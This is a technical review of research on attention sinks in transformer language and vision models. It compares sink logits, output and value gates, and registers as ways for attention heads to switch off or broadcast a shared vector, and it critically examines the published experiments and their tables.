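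A register can affect a head's output even when its value vector is short. Suppose the register scores 5 and the ordinary tokens score 1 and 0, so the register gets 97.6% of the attention. If its value is a tenth as long as theirs, it contributes a vector about 0.098 times the length of an ordinary value, while the ordinary tokens together contribute at most 0.024. Most of what this supposedly idle head adds could then come from the register, and tokens with similarly weak matches would receive nearly the same vector. A register is therefore a poor way to turn a head off, but it can replace a sink that broadcasts a shared vector, which a sink logit or an output gate cannot do.

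A register doesn't break either of Ran-Milo's conditions if we count it as a token. The weights still add up to one, and the register does what the start token does in his task. The model still has a reason to form a sink, and the register gives it a convenient place for one.

### Where the equivalence stops

The formulas all contain a multiplier. An output gate's multiplier depends only on the current token's vector, whereas the implicit gate's depends on how that token's query compares with the keys of all the available tokens in that head.

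One head in Gemma 7B is active only after an apostrophe. It sits in the first layer, where no earlier attention block has moved information between tokens, so the current token's vector contains nothing about the previous token. An output gate computed from that vector could not open for the right tokens. A sink can handle this case because the apostrophe's key produces a high score, which opens the implicit gate.

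In deeper layers the restriction is weaker, because earlier heads may already have copied the relevant information into the current token's vector. Ran-Milo's task doesn't show the difference either, because each token's own type determines whether the output should be zero. A harder test for output gates would be a task in which a head must output zero unless some earlier token matches, with no earlier layer that could find the match.

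Output gates have the advantage that they can close even when a token matches the head's query perfectly, for instance because the head's output would be useless at that point in the sentence. A head with a sink logit can close only by forming a query that lowers all its attention scores, and those same scores determine which tokens it reads when it is open.

The implicit gate also depends on the number of tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* interprets the LSE as a measure of how concentrated the scores are, but many poor matches can raise it as much as one good match. With a sink logit of 5, a single token that scores 8 opens the gate to about 0.953, and so do 3,000 tokens that all score zero. In the second case, the head adds an average of 3,000 poorly matched tokens.

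So a head with a constant threshold must keep its scores low enough for the longest text it will process. The same is true of a head with a first-token sink whose score is constant. In gpt-oss, alternate layers limit attention to a window of 128 tokens. This reduces the problem in those layers, since 128 scores of zero would open the same gate only to 0.46. An output gate depends on the number of tokens only through what earlier layers have written into the current token's vector.

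The designs also differ in how much a model must learn before they work. For a first-token sink, the model must learn to give the first token both a high score and a small value. A sink logit has no value to shrink, and an output gate can start scaling the output at the first step of training. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that this difference explains why a few heads came to dominate early in training in their gated models and more gradually in the others.

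### Which models use which design

Developers of large language models have adopted both sink logits and output gates, and their own reports document the choice for several models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the same formula as gpt-oss and states that a head's total attention can come close to zero. DeepSeek compresses blocks of tokens into single entries, so a key may stand for a whole block, but the sink logit works the same way. Su and colleagues list a third model with sink logits, MiMo-V2-Flash.

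Output gates are common in models that replace most of their softmax attention with mechanisms that need less computation. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that inventories 59 releases, lists several Qwen models in which one layer in four uses gated full softmax attention. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the gate in Qwen3.5 as a sigmoid on the output. Its figures for the fall in first-token attention come from Qiu and colleagues' experimental model, not Qwen3.5.

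| Model | Design | Source |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Sink logit in each head | OpenAI, the developer |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Sink logit in each head | *DeepSeek-V4*, the developer's report |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Sink logit in each head | Su and colleagues, a survey |
| Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8-27B | Gates in the full-attention layers | *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey |
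| Kimi K3 | "Gated MLA", a gated form of compressed attention | *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey |

The inventory lists the largest Qwen3.8 model with full attention and no mention of a gate. The design may have changed, or the label may just be less detailed.

A model that has a substitute for the first-token sink can still use the first token. Fu and colleagues initially describe a sink logit as eliminating the first-token sink, but later acknowledge that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, particularly in the middle layers. The paper's hypothesis is that the model keeps using the first token to add a constant vector to the output, which a sink logit cannot do because it has no value vector. If that's right, the sink logit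 took over one of the first token's functions but not the other. A simpler possibility is that some heads learned to use the first token as their off switch and nothing in training pushed them to change.

The developer MiniMax saw a similar split when it tested sink logits, according to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). The new logit absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity showed no clear or consistent improvement, so MiniMax left the sink logit out of its final design. This result doesn't show that the heads had no use for an off switch, because adding a second one should make little difference to perplexity if the first token already worked well as one.

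Several structures can share the function within one head. Fu and colleagues extend their implicit gate to such cases by subtracting from 1 the attention on every component that absorbs surplus attention and contributes almost nothing. They recommend identifying these components by their high attention weight and short value vector. If the head also has an output gate, the two gate values multiply. For example, if the output gate is 0.5 and the first token takes 90% of the attention, the head's contribution is scaled to 5% of the ordinary average, although someone who looked only at the output gate would conclude that the head was half active.

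## What happens to sinks when models are trained with a different architecture

The formulas show that a gate can perform the same function as a sink, but not that trained models use it that way. If they do, models with a suitable gate should form fewer sinks, while models whose gate can't perform that function should still form them. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time.

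Their baseline model follows Llama and has 32 layers of 32 heads. The stated training budget is 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. Their *sink ratio* is the share of heads that pass Gu and colleagues' 30% threshold, here applied to any position in the first half of a 64-token text. The baseline's ratio was 46.0%, or about 471 of its 1,024 heads, at a perplexity of 10.1.

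Ordinary training settings also affect the ratio. Changing the learning rate moved it between 39.2% and 51.5% while perplexity stayed within 0.1 of the baseline, and doubling the training data raised it to 63.3%. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that their architectures caused it.

### Which gates make sinks disappear

Sun and colleagues trained eight gated models, which differ in what the gate depends on and how many multipliers it has.

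| What the gate depends on | Multipliers | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current vector | One per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current vector | One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current vector | One for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| The token's identity | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| The token's position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
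| Nothing (a learned constant) | One per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | One per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | One for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |

The constant gates are a good control because they give the model no new ability. A head's output $o_i$ passes through a matrix $W_O$ before it joins the residual stream. If $c$ holds the constant multipliers, then

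$$(o_i \odot c)\, W_O = o_i \,(\mathrm{diag}(c)\, W_O)$$

so the model could get the same result by changing $W_O$. If sinks disappeared merely because a model had extra parameters or an extra multiplication, the constant gates should have removed them too. A gate computed from the current vector can do something that no choice of $W_O$ can, which is to scale the same head differently for different tokens. A sink with a value of zero also does this, as the proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* shows for sink logits.

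The two results near 31% fit this explanation. A gate that depends only on the token's identity can close a head for every comma, but it can't close the head for commas in some contexts and leave it open in others. A gate with one multiplier for all heads can respond to context, but it can only turn all the heads down together. Each gate could therefore replace only some sinks. These drops are only moderately larger than those caused by changing the learning rate, so they are weaker evidence than the drops to 4.5% and 6.4%.

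Qiu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 15-billion-parameter models. The first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention without a gate, 36.4% with a constant gate, and 30.1% when all heads shared the same multipliers. Their most useful variant replaced the usual sigmoid with $0.5 + 0.5\,\sigma(x)$, so each head still had its own input-dependent gate, but the gate could never go below one half. The first token kept 45.1% of the attention. A gate therefore replaces the sink only if it can close, as one would expect if the sink serves as an off switch.

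The constant gate also lowered perplexity, from 6.026 to 5.917. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gate helped by adding nonlinearity, but multiplying by a constant is linear. The gate more likely changed how training went, for example by halving every head's output at the start.

### Whether gated heads still switch off

If the off switch has moved into the gates, heads in the gated models should still add almost nothing for many tokens. Sun and colleagues infer that this happens because the sinks disappear. They did not report the gates' values or the size of the heads' outputs, so their experiments don't show whether it does.

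Qiu and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. Their per-channel gates had an average value of only 0.116. The gates reduced the average size of the numbers in the attention output from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the figure for the model without gates, which produced its small outputs with sinks. Qiu and colleagues also multiplied the ungated outputs by the average gate value, as if the gate were uniform. This produced fewer near-zero numbers than the real gates did, so the real gates suppressed some numbers more than others.

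These averages are the best evidence that the function moved, but a head that is fully on for a few tokens and off for the rest can have the same average output as one that is slightly on for all of them. The measurements also come before $W_O$, which could enlarge the small outputs. A direct test would count how often each head adds almost nothing to a token, with and without gates.

In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) examined a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. For each layer, they found the strongest pattern that the attention output shared across token positions. This pattern often matched the columns of the attention map that drew the most attention before the gate, but the match was much weaker after it. They conclude that the gate specifically weakens structure associated with sinks.

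That may overstate it. They counted any position as a sink if it drew at least half as much attention as the layer's top position, so every layer has a sink by definition, however evenly it spreads its attention. The gate left 4.7% of the energy (the squared size) of the patterns most aligned with these positions and 4.4% of the energy of the least aligned ones. The shares differed substantially only after they standardized each channel, at 74.0% and 94.5%. Without standardization, the gate reduced nearly everything by about the same proportion, as one would expect if most heads are idle most of the time.

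Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that heads need an off switch. They applied RMSNorm to each head's output instead of adding a gate. RMSNorm rescales the output to a roughly fixed length, so a head can't add a shorter vector when it has nothing useful to contribute. Perplexity still improved from 6.026 to 5.847. Perhaps an idle head added the same vector every time and the rest of the model learned to cancel it. Or the nonlinearity of the rescaling may have helped more than the missing off switch hurt. They did not report this model's sink count, which would have helped to choose between these explanations.

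### Attention weights that need not add up to one

Before these gating experiments, Gu and colleagues had made sinks almost disappear by replacing softmax with sigmoid attention. Another function that gives positive weights without a fixed total had a similar effect, with a sink ratio of 0.80% and a loss of 3.69, compared with 18.18% and 3.73 for softmax. Sinks were also nearly absent when the weights could be negative, but the loss was higher, between 3.85 and 3.99. These results agree with Ran-Milo's argument for sinks, which depends on a minimum total weight.

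Gu and colleagues' measure can't show whether the heads of these models switch off. The weights have no fixed total, so they divided each one by the sum before counting sinks. If one head gives ten tokens a weight of 0.001 each and another gives them 1 each, both heads give every token 10% after the division, although the first adds almost nothing and the second adds a great deal.

Gu and colleagues studied models with up to one billion parameters. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) later compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one softmax and one sigmoid, that another group had trained with matching settings and computing budgets. The softmax model's heads concentrated their attention more and were more likely to form sinks, so the difference persists at a larger scale. However, this comparison also measures where attention goes, not how much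 each head adds.

### Sinks without massive activations

In the baseline model, massive activations help create the sink. The first token acquires a few very large values in an early layer, and these dominate its vector after RMSNorm. The attention block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the first token is, so each head can learn to give it a high score.

Sun and colleagues interfered with this process in several ways. One model had a second normalization layer at the end of each block, which limits how large a value the block can add. Its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but its sink ratio was 44.7%. Another model used Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each number separately, so a huge value in one channel can't shrink the others. Its largest activation was 153, yet its sink ratio rose to 61.0%, with a perplexity of 10.0. (Other experiments with Dynamic Tanh have gone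 less well.) The sinks survived in both models, though the rise in the second may not mean much, because changing the feed-forward block to an older design gave a ratio of 69.3%.

Here the sink remained, but the model produced it differently. Massive activations had made the first token easy for every head to recognize, and something else must do this in the Dynamic Tanh model. Sun and colleagues saw that this model still used the first token as a stable reference point, but they did not work out how. The first token attends only to itself, so each attention block transforms it the same way in every text. A model with any of these designs could learn to use this regularity.

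Qiu and colleagues found the same separation when they gated the values. The largest activations fell from an average of 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that the two phenomena work together to prevent attention from mixing tokens too much, and disputes the idea that they coincide by accident. If so, the Dynamic Tanh model must either limit mixing in some other way or work with more of it. Sun and colleagues did not measure mixing, so their perplexity figures can't show which of these happens.

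### Small heads have fewer sinks and perform worse

Relocation does not readily explain the effect of making heads smaller. A head's dimension is the number of entries in each of its query and key vectors, which is 128 in the baseline model. Sun and colleagues first reduced it while keeping 32 heads, which also made the attention block smaller. They then reduced it while adding heads to keep the total dimension at 4,096.

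| Head dimension | Sink ratio with 32 heads | Perplexity | Sink ratio with total dimension 4,096 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% (512 heads) | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% (256 heads) | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% (128 heads) | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% (64 heads) | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% (32 heads) | 10.1 |

The proposed geometric explanation is that a head must keep the first token's key well apart from all the others to form a sink, and a small head has little room to do this. Roughly, a constant high score for the first token needs its own direction, which takes up one of 128 dimensions in a large head but one of eight in the smallest.

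Sun and colleagues conclude that the number of heads matters much less than their dimension. The two halves of the table show that this holds for large heads but not for small ones. At a dimension of 16, going from 32 to 256 heads roughly tripled the sink ratio. A lack of room in each head can't fully explain this increase, since the heads have the same dimension. Gu and colleagues, working with much smaller models, reported that the multi-head design did not affect whether sinks emerge. The two findings need not conflict, because even the smallest heads in Sun and colleagues' models formed some sinks.

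The small-head models have no gate or other obvious substitute for sinks, and they perform worse. They may have lost a useful function, but small heads are also worse at matching queries with keys, which would raise perplexity even if sinks were useless. Poor performance alone doesn't seem to remove sinks, since a model with a simplified feed-forward block had a perplexity of 12.5 and a sink ratio of 58.9%. Adding gates to the small-head models could separate the two effects. If much of the damage came from heads being unable to turn off their output, gates should help small heads more than large ones.

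### Training only on late positions

Sinks also became rarer when Sun and colleagues kept the architecture the same but changed which predictions counted toward the training loss. The loss normally covers every position in a text, but in four runs it covered only positions after the first 1,024 or 2,048.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
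| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are mainly a by-product of training on short contexts. In their view, heads that need only nearby words use the first token to reduce the influence of distant ones, which a model trained only on long contexts doesn't need to do. But a head at position 3,000 has far more distant words to ignore than a head at position 50, so if anything it should need the sink more. The conclusion also seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that sinks become more common as training texts get longer.

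The way they counted sinks may also explain this result. They used 64-token texts for every model, including these four. In training these four, predictions at such early positions never counted towards the loss, so the models learned to process the opening tokens only in ways that helped with predictions a thousand or more tokens later. A low sink ratio on such short texts is therefore weak evidence about what a head does at position 3,000, where the models were trained to predict.

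The sinks may also have moved. Gu and colleagues found that a sink's position depends on the training data and the loss. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every training text, the sink moved to that token. When they excluded a five-token prefix from the loss, sinks appeared among those five tokens instead of only on the first. The late-position models have a similar prefix of more than a thousand tokens, although the comparison is inexact because Gu and colleagues used a special attention pattern for theirs. If a sink formed at position 500, a 64-token text would be too short to show it.

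The massive activations suggest the same thing. They grew about tenfold in three of the four runs, although the baseline model uses them to make sinks. That growth would be odd if the models no longer used them, but nobody has checked what the later tokens attend to. Measuring the sink ratio on full-length texts, at the positions that counted in training, would be an easy way to check.

### Does suppression without loss show that sinks are unnecessary?

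Sun and colleagues deny that the overlap between sinks and massive activations is functionally necessary. The Dynamic Tanh model supports this, since its sinks don't depend on massive activations. The paper still attributes a function to the sinks themselves, which it describes as makeshift gates. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, the conference version, adds in its summary for general readers that sinks help a model process local sentence structure.

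Sun and colleagues also claim that sinks can be suppressed on their own without hurting performance, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The per-head and per-channel gates also removed the massive activations, and they supplied a substitute. Small heads supplied no obvious substitute, but perplexity rose. The remaining evidence comes from the late-position runs. Three of them kept perplexity at 10.0 or 10.1, but it is unclear whether the sinks had gone in those runs.

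The gating results are better evidence that sinks have a function than that they don't. Sinks remain when gates are constant or can't close, but disappear when each head gets a gate that can close in response to the input. This would be hard to explain if sinks were useless.

Sinks could be an accident of training that gates prevent by weakening the training signal, but weakening the signal is probably not enough. Kim and colleagues found that gates reduce the signal that reaches the first token's value, which might stop a sink from growing. But a constant gate also reduces that signal, and when Qiu and colleagues trained a model with a constant gate that had an average value of 0.335, the first token still received 36.4% of the attention. The per-head and per-channel gates did weaken the signal more, however.

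In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the opposite intervention by training models from scratch with two changes that make the first-token sink form sooner and add no parameters. Sinks normally take time to form. In Gu and colleagues' small models, they appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a run of 20,000. Both of Peng and colleagues' changes performed better than an ordinary transformer and about as well as gated attention.

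If sinks were useless or harmful, it would be surprising for more sinks and fewer sinks to help equally. The result makes sense if a model benefits from having a working off switch early, whether it is a sink or a gate. But the changes could have helped for other reasons, and comparable scores don't prove that the two designs work the same way. To find out whether models need an off switch, researchers would have to train models that have neither a sink nor anything that can take its place.

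## When the removed structure was doing more than one job

An output gate can turn a head off, but it can't supply a vector that the head used to add. If some sinks do supply such a vector, gates replace only part of what the sinks did.

Fesser and colleagues studied this problem in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The models also have a summary token, whose final vector describes the whole image. Tokens can attend in both directions, so no patch has the special position that the first token has in a language model. In DINOv2-G, a large image model trained without labels, the summary token is the main sink in the early layers, and patches are the main sinks in the deeper ones.

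### One attention pattern, two functions

A sink whose value vector is close to zero produces a no-op. If the value vector has an ordinary length, the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink, which Fesser and colleagues call a *broadcast*. Both cases look the same on an attention map, so the researchers used two other measurements to distinguish them.

One is the length of the sink's value divided by the average length of the other values in the same head. The other describes the head's whole update, a matrix $O$ with one row for each token. If token $i$ gives the sink a share $a_i$ of its attention and little to anything else, its row is roughly $a_i v_s$. All the rows are then multiples of a single vector, so the matrix has a rank of about one. Small contributions from other tokens raise the exact rank, so the researchers used the *stable rank*:

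$$\mathrm{sr}(O) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$ measure the strength of the independent patterns in the update. Two equally strong patterns give a stable rank of 2, while two patterns with one three times as strong as the other give 1.11. A broadcast should have an ordinary value length and a stable rank close to 1.

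The sinks in DINOv2-G fell into two groups. In the early and middle layers, most had values less than a fifth of the usual length, which suggests a no-op. In the deeper layers, they had ordinary values and updates with a stable rank near 1. So one model can use the same attention pattern for both functions.

A broadcast doesn't make tokens more alike, because adding the same vector to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. Both kinds of sink can therefore limit over-mixing, so Barbero and colleagues' explanation of sinks as a way to limit mixing could apply to either.

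### Changing a sink's value or its attention

Fesser and colleagues tested whether the two groups had different functions by altering individual sinks in trained vision transformers and measuring how much the patches' final vectors changed.

| Change | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use a sink value from another image | Little effect | Much less effect than an ordinary value |
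| Insert the value of an ordinary token | Much more disruptive | Much more disruptive than another sink's value |
| Remove attention to the sink | Much more disruptive | Large effect |

Only the last change alters the attention weights. The no-op sinks behaved like the one in the researchers' small one-head network. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero removes a vector that the later layers depend on.

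Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary value. If the sink carried information about the particular image, the swap should have misled the patches. Fesser and colleagues conclude that, in the heads they tested, the shared vector is largely the same for every image. "Broadcast" is therefore a slightly misleading name here, since most of what the sink adds is closer to a constant than to information about the image. A learned constant might do the same job, with a multiplier to set how much of it each token receives. As with any ablation, the damage doesn't show that a model trained without this constant would need it.

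### What gates do to each kind of sink

Fesser and colleagues then trained four versions of ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads. One was unchanged, one had Qiu and colleagues' per-channel output gates, one had a new part called a *global pathway*, and one had both.

The pathway pools all the tokens into one vector $g$ and adds it back to each token:

$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_V x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W_O\, g$$

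The learned weights $\pi_j$ add up to one, $o_i$ is the ordinary attention update, and $\gamma_i$ is a multiplier between 0 and 1. Since $g$ doesn't belong to any token, no head can attend to it, so it can't become a sink. A model could still ignore the pathway and broadcast through attention, as a two-layer model did in a simpler task. The researchers therefore penalized the share of the attention update that all $n$ tokens have in common:

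$$\frac{n\,\|\bar o\|^2}{\sum_i \|o_i\|^2}$$

Here $\bar o$ is the average update. The ratio is 1 if every token receives the same update and 0 if the updates average to zero.

They tested the quality of the models' representations by training simple linear classifiers on the outputs. ImageNet accuracy measures how often a classifier names an image's category correctly. For ADE20K and VOC12, the classifier labels every part of an image, and the score measures how much the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, with 1 being perfect.

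| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gates, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

Fesser and colleagues infer that gates took over the no-op and shifted shared communication towards broadcast sinks, and that the global pathway then took over much of that communication. The counts are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it.

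A head counted as having a sink in an image if at least 90% of the tokens gave the same token half or more of their attention. The sink counted as a no-op if its value vector was at most 20% as long as the average, and as a broadcast if it was at least 50% as long. Excluding the first layer left 368 heads, so even 3.80 sinks per image is only about 1% of them.

The fall in no-op sinks depends on this rule. If every token has to give the sink half its attention, the unchanged model has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so gates have almost none to remove. The rise in broadcast sinks is more robust. Under the same stricter rule, their number rises from 0.02 to 1.56 per image, and it still rises when every token must give the sink 90% of its attention.

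These additional sinks may not broadcast anything. The counting rule uses the length of the value vector before the gate acts, and it doesn't check the rank of the update. Without gates, a head that attends mostly to a value vector of ordinary length must add a substantial vector, but a gated head can do the same and add nothing because its gate is closed. The rule would still count this no-op as a broadcast. About half of the gated model's sinks were on the summary token, which has an ordinary use elsewhere in the model, so there may be little pressure for its value vector to shrink.

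The researchers also computed the penalty before the gate, so it would discourage a large shared vector whether or not the gate later blocked it. The fall from 3.80 to 0.53 therefore doesn't show how many of the 3.80 sinks are real broadcasts. Measuring each sink's contribution after the gate would show this.

The classifier scores also need some caution because each model comes from one training run, which stopped after 50 of the 100 planned passes through the data, before the learning rate had fallen to its final level. The model with both additions has the best ADE20K and VOC12 scores, but it beats the unchanged model by only 0.005 and 0.009, which may be due to chance. In a separate set of fully trained models, ordinary runs that differed only in random seed had standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.016 on the same tasks, although the test procedure was different.

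The drop is much larger in the model with only the global pathway and the penalty, which had the fewest sinks and the worst scores. Adding gates raised this model's ImageNet accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the unchanged model.

A possible reason is that the penalty also discouraged no-ops. It depends on the proportion of the update that tokens share, not on the update's size, so when all the heads in a layer are idle, even a tiny leftover that every token receives can produce a high penalty. Gates would make no-ops possible again, because a head can be idle after the gate while its ungated output still varies between tokens.

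The comparison with the unchanged model is harder to interpret because the initial scaling factors differed. Fesser and colleagues started the factor on each block's output at 1 in the two penalized models and at 0.0001 in the other two. They didn't train an unpenalized model with the larger factor. The model with both additions also started at 1 and performed well, so the larger factor alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

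### Registers can take over both functions

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied image patches whose vectors were unusually long. These *outlier tokens* tend to lie in plain background areas, where a patch has little local detail to store. A classifier trained to recognize an image from one patch was much more accurate with an outlier than with an ordinary patch. The model therefore seemed to be using these patches to hold information about the whole image as well as their own part of it.

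"Vision Transformers Need Registers" added extra tokens, called registers, which the model could use to store and process global information and which were discarded at the end. The outlier patches that had been used for this disappeared. The researchers objected only to the computation taking place in patches that were supposed to represent the image, so they aimed to relocate it and described doing so, though they didn't use that term.

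Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, then moved the outliers without retraining the model. They identified a small set of neurons that produce the very large values and redirected their activity to an extra, untrained token. The results were comparable to those of models with trained registers. Because the original weights did not change, this is unusually direct evidence that the rest of the network needs some token to hold these values, but that it hardly matters whether that token is a particular patch.

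Fesser and colleagues found that in a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers received nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks on patches and the summary token. Most of the register sinks had short value vectors, as no-ops do, but a smaller group had ordinary ones and updates with a rank near 1, so the registers took over both functions.

Registers may not hold exactly the same information as the outlier patches they replace. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) compared the two in DINOv2. Register features corresponded more closely to high-level visual concepts, while outlier features were more often about structure or texture. Registers could hold better information because they don't also have to represent a patch, or some of the information in the outliers could be left over from the patch itself.

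Early evidence that outliers hold information about the whole image seems to conflict with the finding that broadcast sinks add much the same vector for every image, but both can be true. A classifier uses a token's entire vector, whereas an attention head uses only the part that its value matrix selects, which could be the same for every image. The outliers and the broadcast sinks also may not always be the same tokens.

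Moving a sink to a register doesn't necessarily remove the extreme activations that come with it. In image models, registers had moved the outliers out of the patches. Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, added registers to BERT, an older language model. Perplexity barely changed, from 4.52 to 4.53, but their measure of the largest activations rose from 812 to 1,206. With a learned sink and no registers, it fell to 42.

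If registers can broadcast and gates can't, a model should benefit from having both. Fesser and colleagues tested combinations of registers and gates by training three models of each kind for the full 100 passes.

| Model | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.166 ± 0.006 | 0.438 ± 0.016 |
| Registers | 0.187 ± 0.002 | 0.499 ± 0.001 |
| One gate per head | 0.185 ± 0.0003 | 0.476 ± 0.006 |
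| Both | 0.199 ± 0.003 | 0.524 ± 0.013 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the three models. On ADE20K, adding registers alone raised the score by 0.021, and adding gates alone raised it by 0.019. Adding both raised it by 0.033, which is closer to the sum of the separate gains, 0.040, than to either one. The corresponding VOC12 gains were 0.061, 0.038 and 0.086. These results suggest that registers and gates help in partly different ways, but they don't show that broadcasting is the difference. ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 69% in every model, so measuring only that would have shown no effect of either change.

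### Two functions in one gate

The same approach can help explain why gates on values improve language models. Richard Zhe Wang argues in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* that these gates have two functions. He calls the no-op *abstention*: a head adds nothing when nothing relevant matches its query. *Noise filtering* means weakening a value because of what it contains. He expects values to need filtering because a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and a head that uses one also receives traces of others.

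A sink logit can provide abstention but no filtering, since it takes attention away from all the real tokens in proportion. Wang compared it with two kinds of value gate. His *norm gate* closes when a value vector is short:

$$g_j = \sigma\!\left(8\left(\frac{\|v_j\|}{\sqrt d} - \tau\right)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the head's dimension, and each head learns its own threshold $\tau$. In his *projection gate*, $g_j = \sigma(w \cdot v_j + b)$, each head learns a vector $w$ and a number $b$, so the gate can also respond to the value's direction.

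He trained these versions, and combinations of them, at sizes from 10 million to 350 million parameters. He ran each version three times with different random seeds. Versions with the same seed read the same text in the same order, so he subtracted their losses pair by pair to remove some of the random variation. The table gives the average reduction in loss, with standard errors. The last two rows show how much adding a value gate reduces the loss when the model already has a sink logit.

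| Change | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink logit | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
| Norm gate | 0.0037 ± 0.0026 | 0.0069 ± 0.0008 | 0.0059 ± 0.0012 | – |
| Projection gate | 0.0113 ± 0.0029 | 0.0094 ± 0.0011 | 0.0091 ± 0.0011 | – |
| Sink logit and norm gate | 0.0177 ± 0.0037 | 0.0106 ± 0.0015 | 0.0087 ± 0.0021 | 0.0187 ± 0.0060 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 0.0221 ± 0.0029 | 0.0133 ± 0.0018 | 0.0106 ± 0.0022 | 0.0193 ± 0.0057 |
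| Norm gate, added to sink logit | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 |
| Projection gate, added to sink logit | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

The benefits of a sink logit and a value gate should roughly add up if each does something the other can't, whereas a model with one would gain nothing from the other if they did exactly the same job. At 50 million parameters, the sink logit saves 0.0068 and the projection gate saves 0.0094. Together they save 0.0133, which is closer to the sum of 0.0162 than to the larger saving alone. Wang concludes that the functions are largely separate, with a small overlap.

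The overlap is small in units of loss, but it can be large relative to the benefits. At 124 million parameters, a sink logit lowers the loss by 0.0052 on its own, but by only 0.0015 in a model that already has a projection gate, and in one of the three pairs it made that model slightly worse. So the projection gate seems to provide most of what the sink logit offers at this size. There is stronger evidence that the gate adds something to the sink logit, since adding it helped in every pair at every size. The gate therefore probably does something besides abstention.

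Near-additive benefits could also come from two imperfect off switches that work in different heads. Wang therefore tested whether a gate scales the tokens within one attention average differently. A pure off switch would scale them all by the same amount, so the standard deviation of the gate values within each average would be zero. For the norm gate it was 0.054 at 10 million parameters and 0.177 at 124 million, and for the projection gate it reached 0.228, so both gates do distinguish between tokens.

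Wang also trained a norm gate that could move attention from one token to another but kept the sum of the attention weights at one. This gate stayed almost fully open and brought no measurable benefit. The value gates therefore help only when they can lower the total, as an off switch does. Wang counts the reduction as filtering because it depends on the content of the values, but he acknowledges that the loss can't be used to separate the removal of interference from other uses of the reduction.

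The gates may also give a head another way to do nothing. The tokens they weaken most include line breaks, full stops, commas and common words such as "the". In the 124-million-parameter models, the identity of the token explained about 80% of the variation in gate values. Closing the gates on common tokens would give a head several harmless places to put its attention, so part of what Wang measures as filtering could be a no-op. His experiments with added interference do suggest that the gates respond to content as well.

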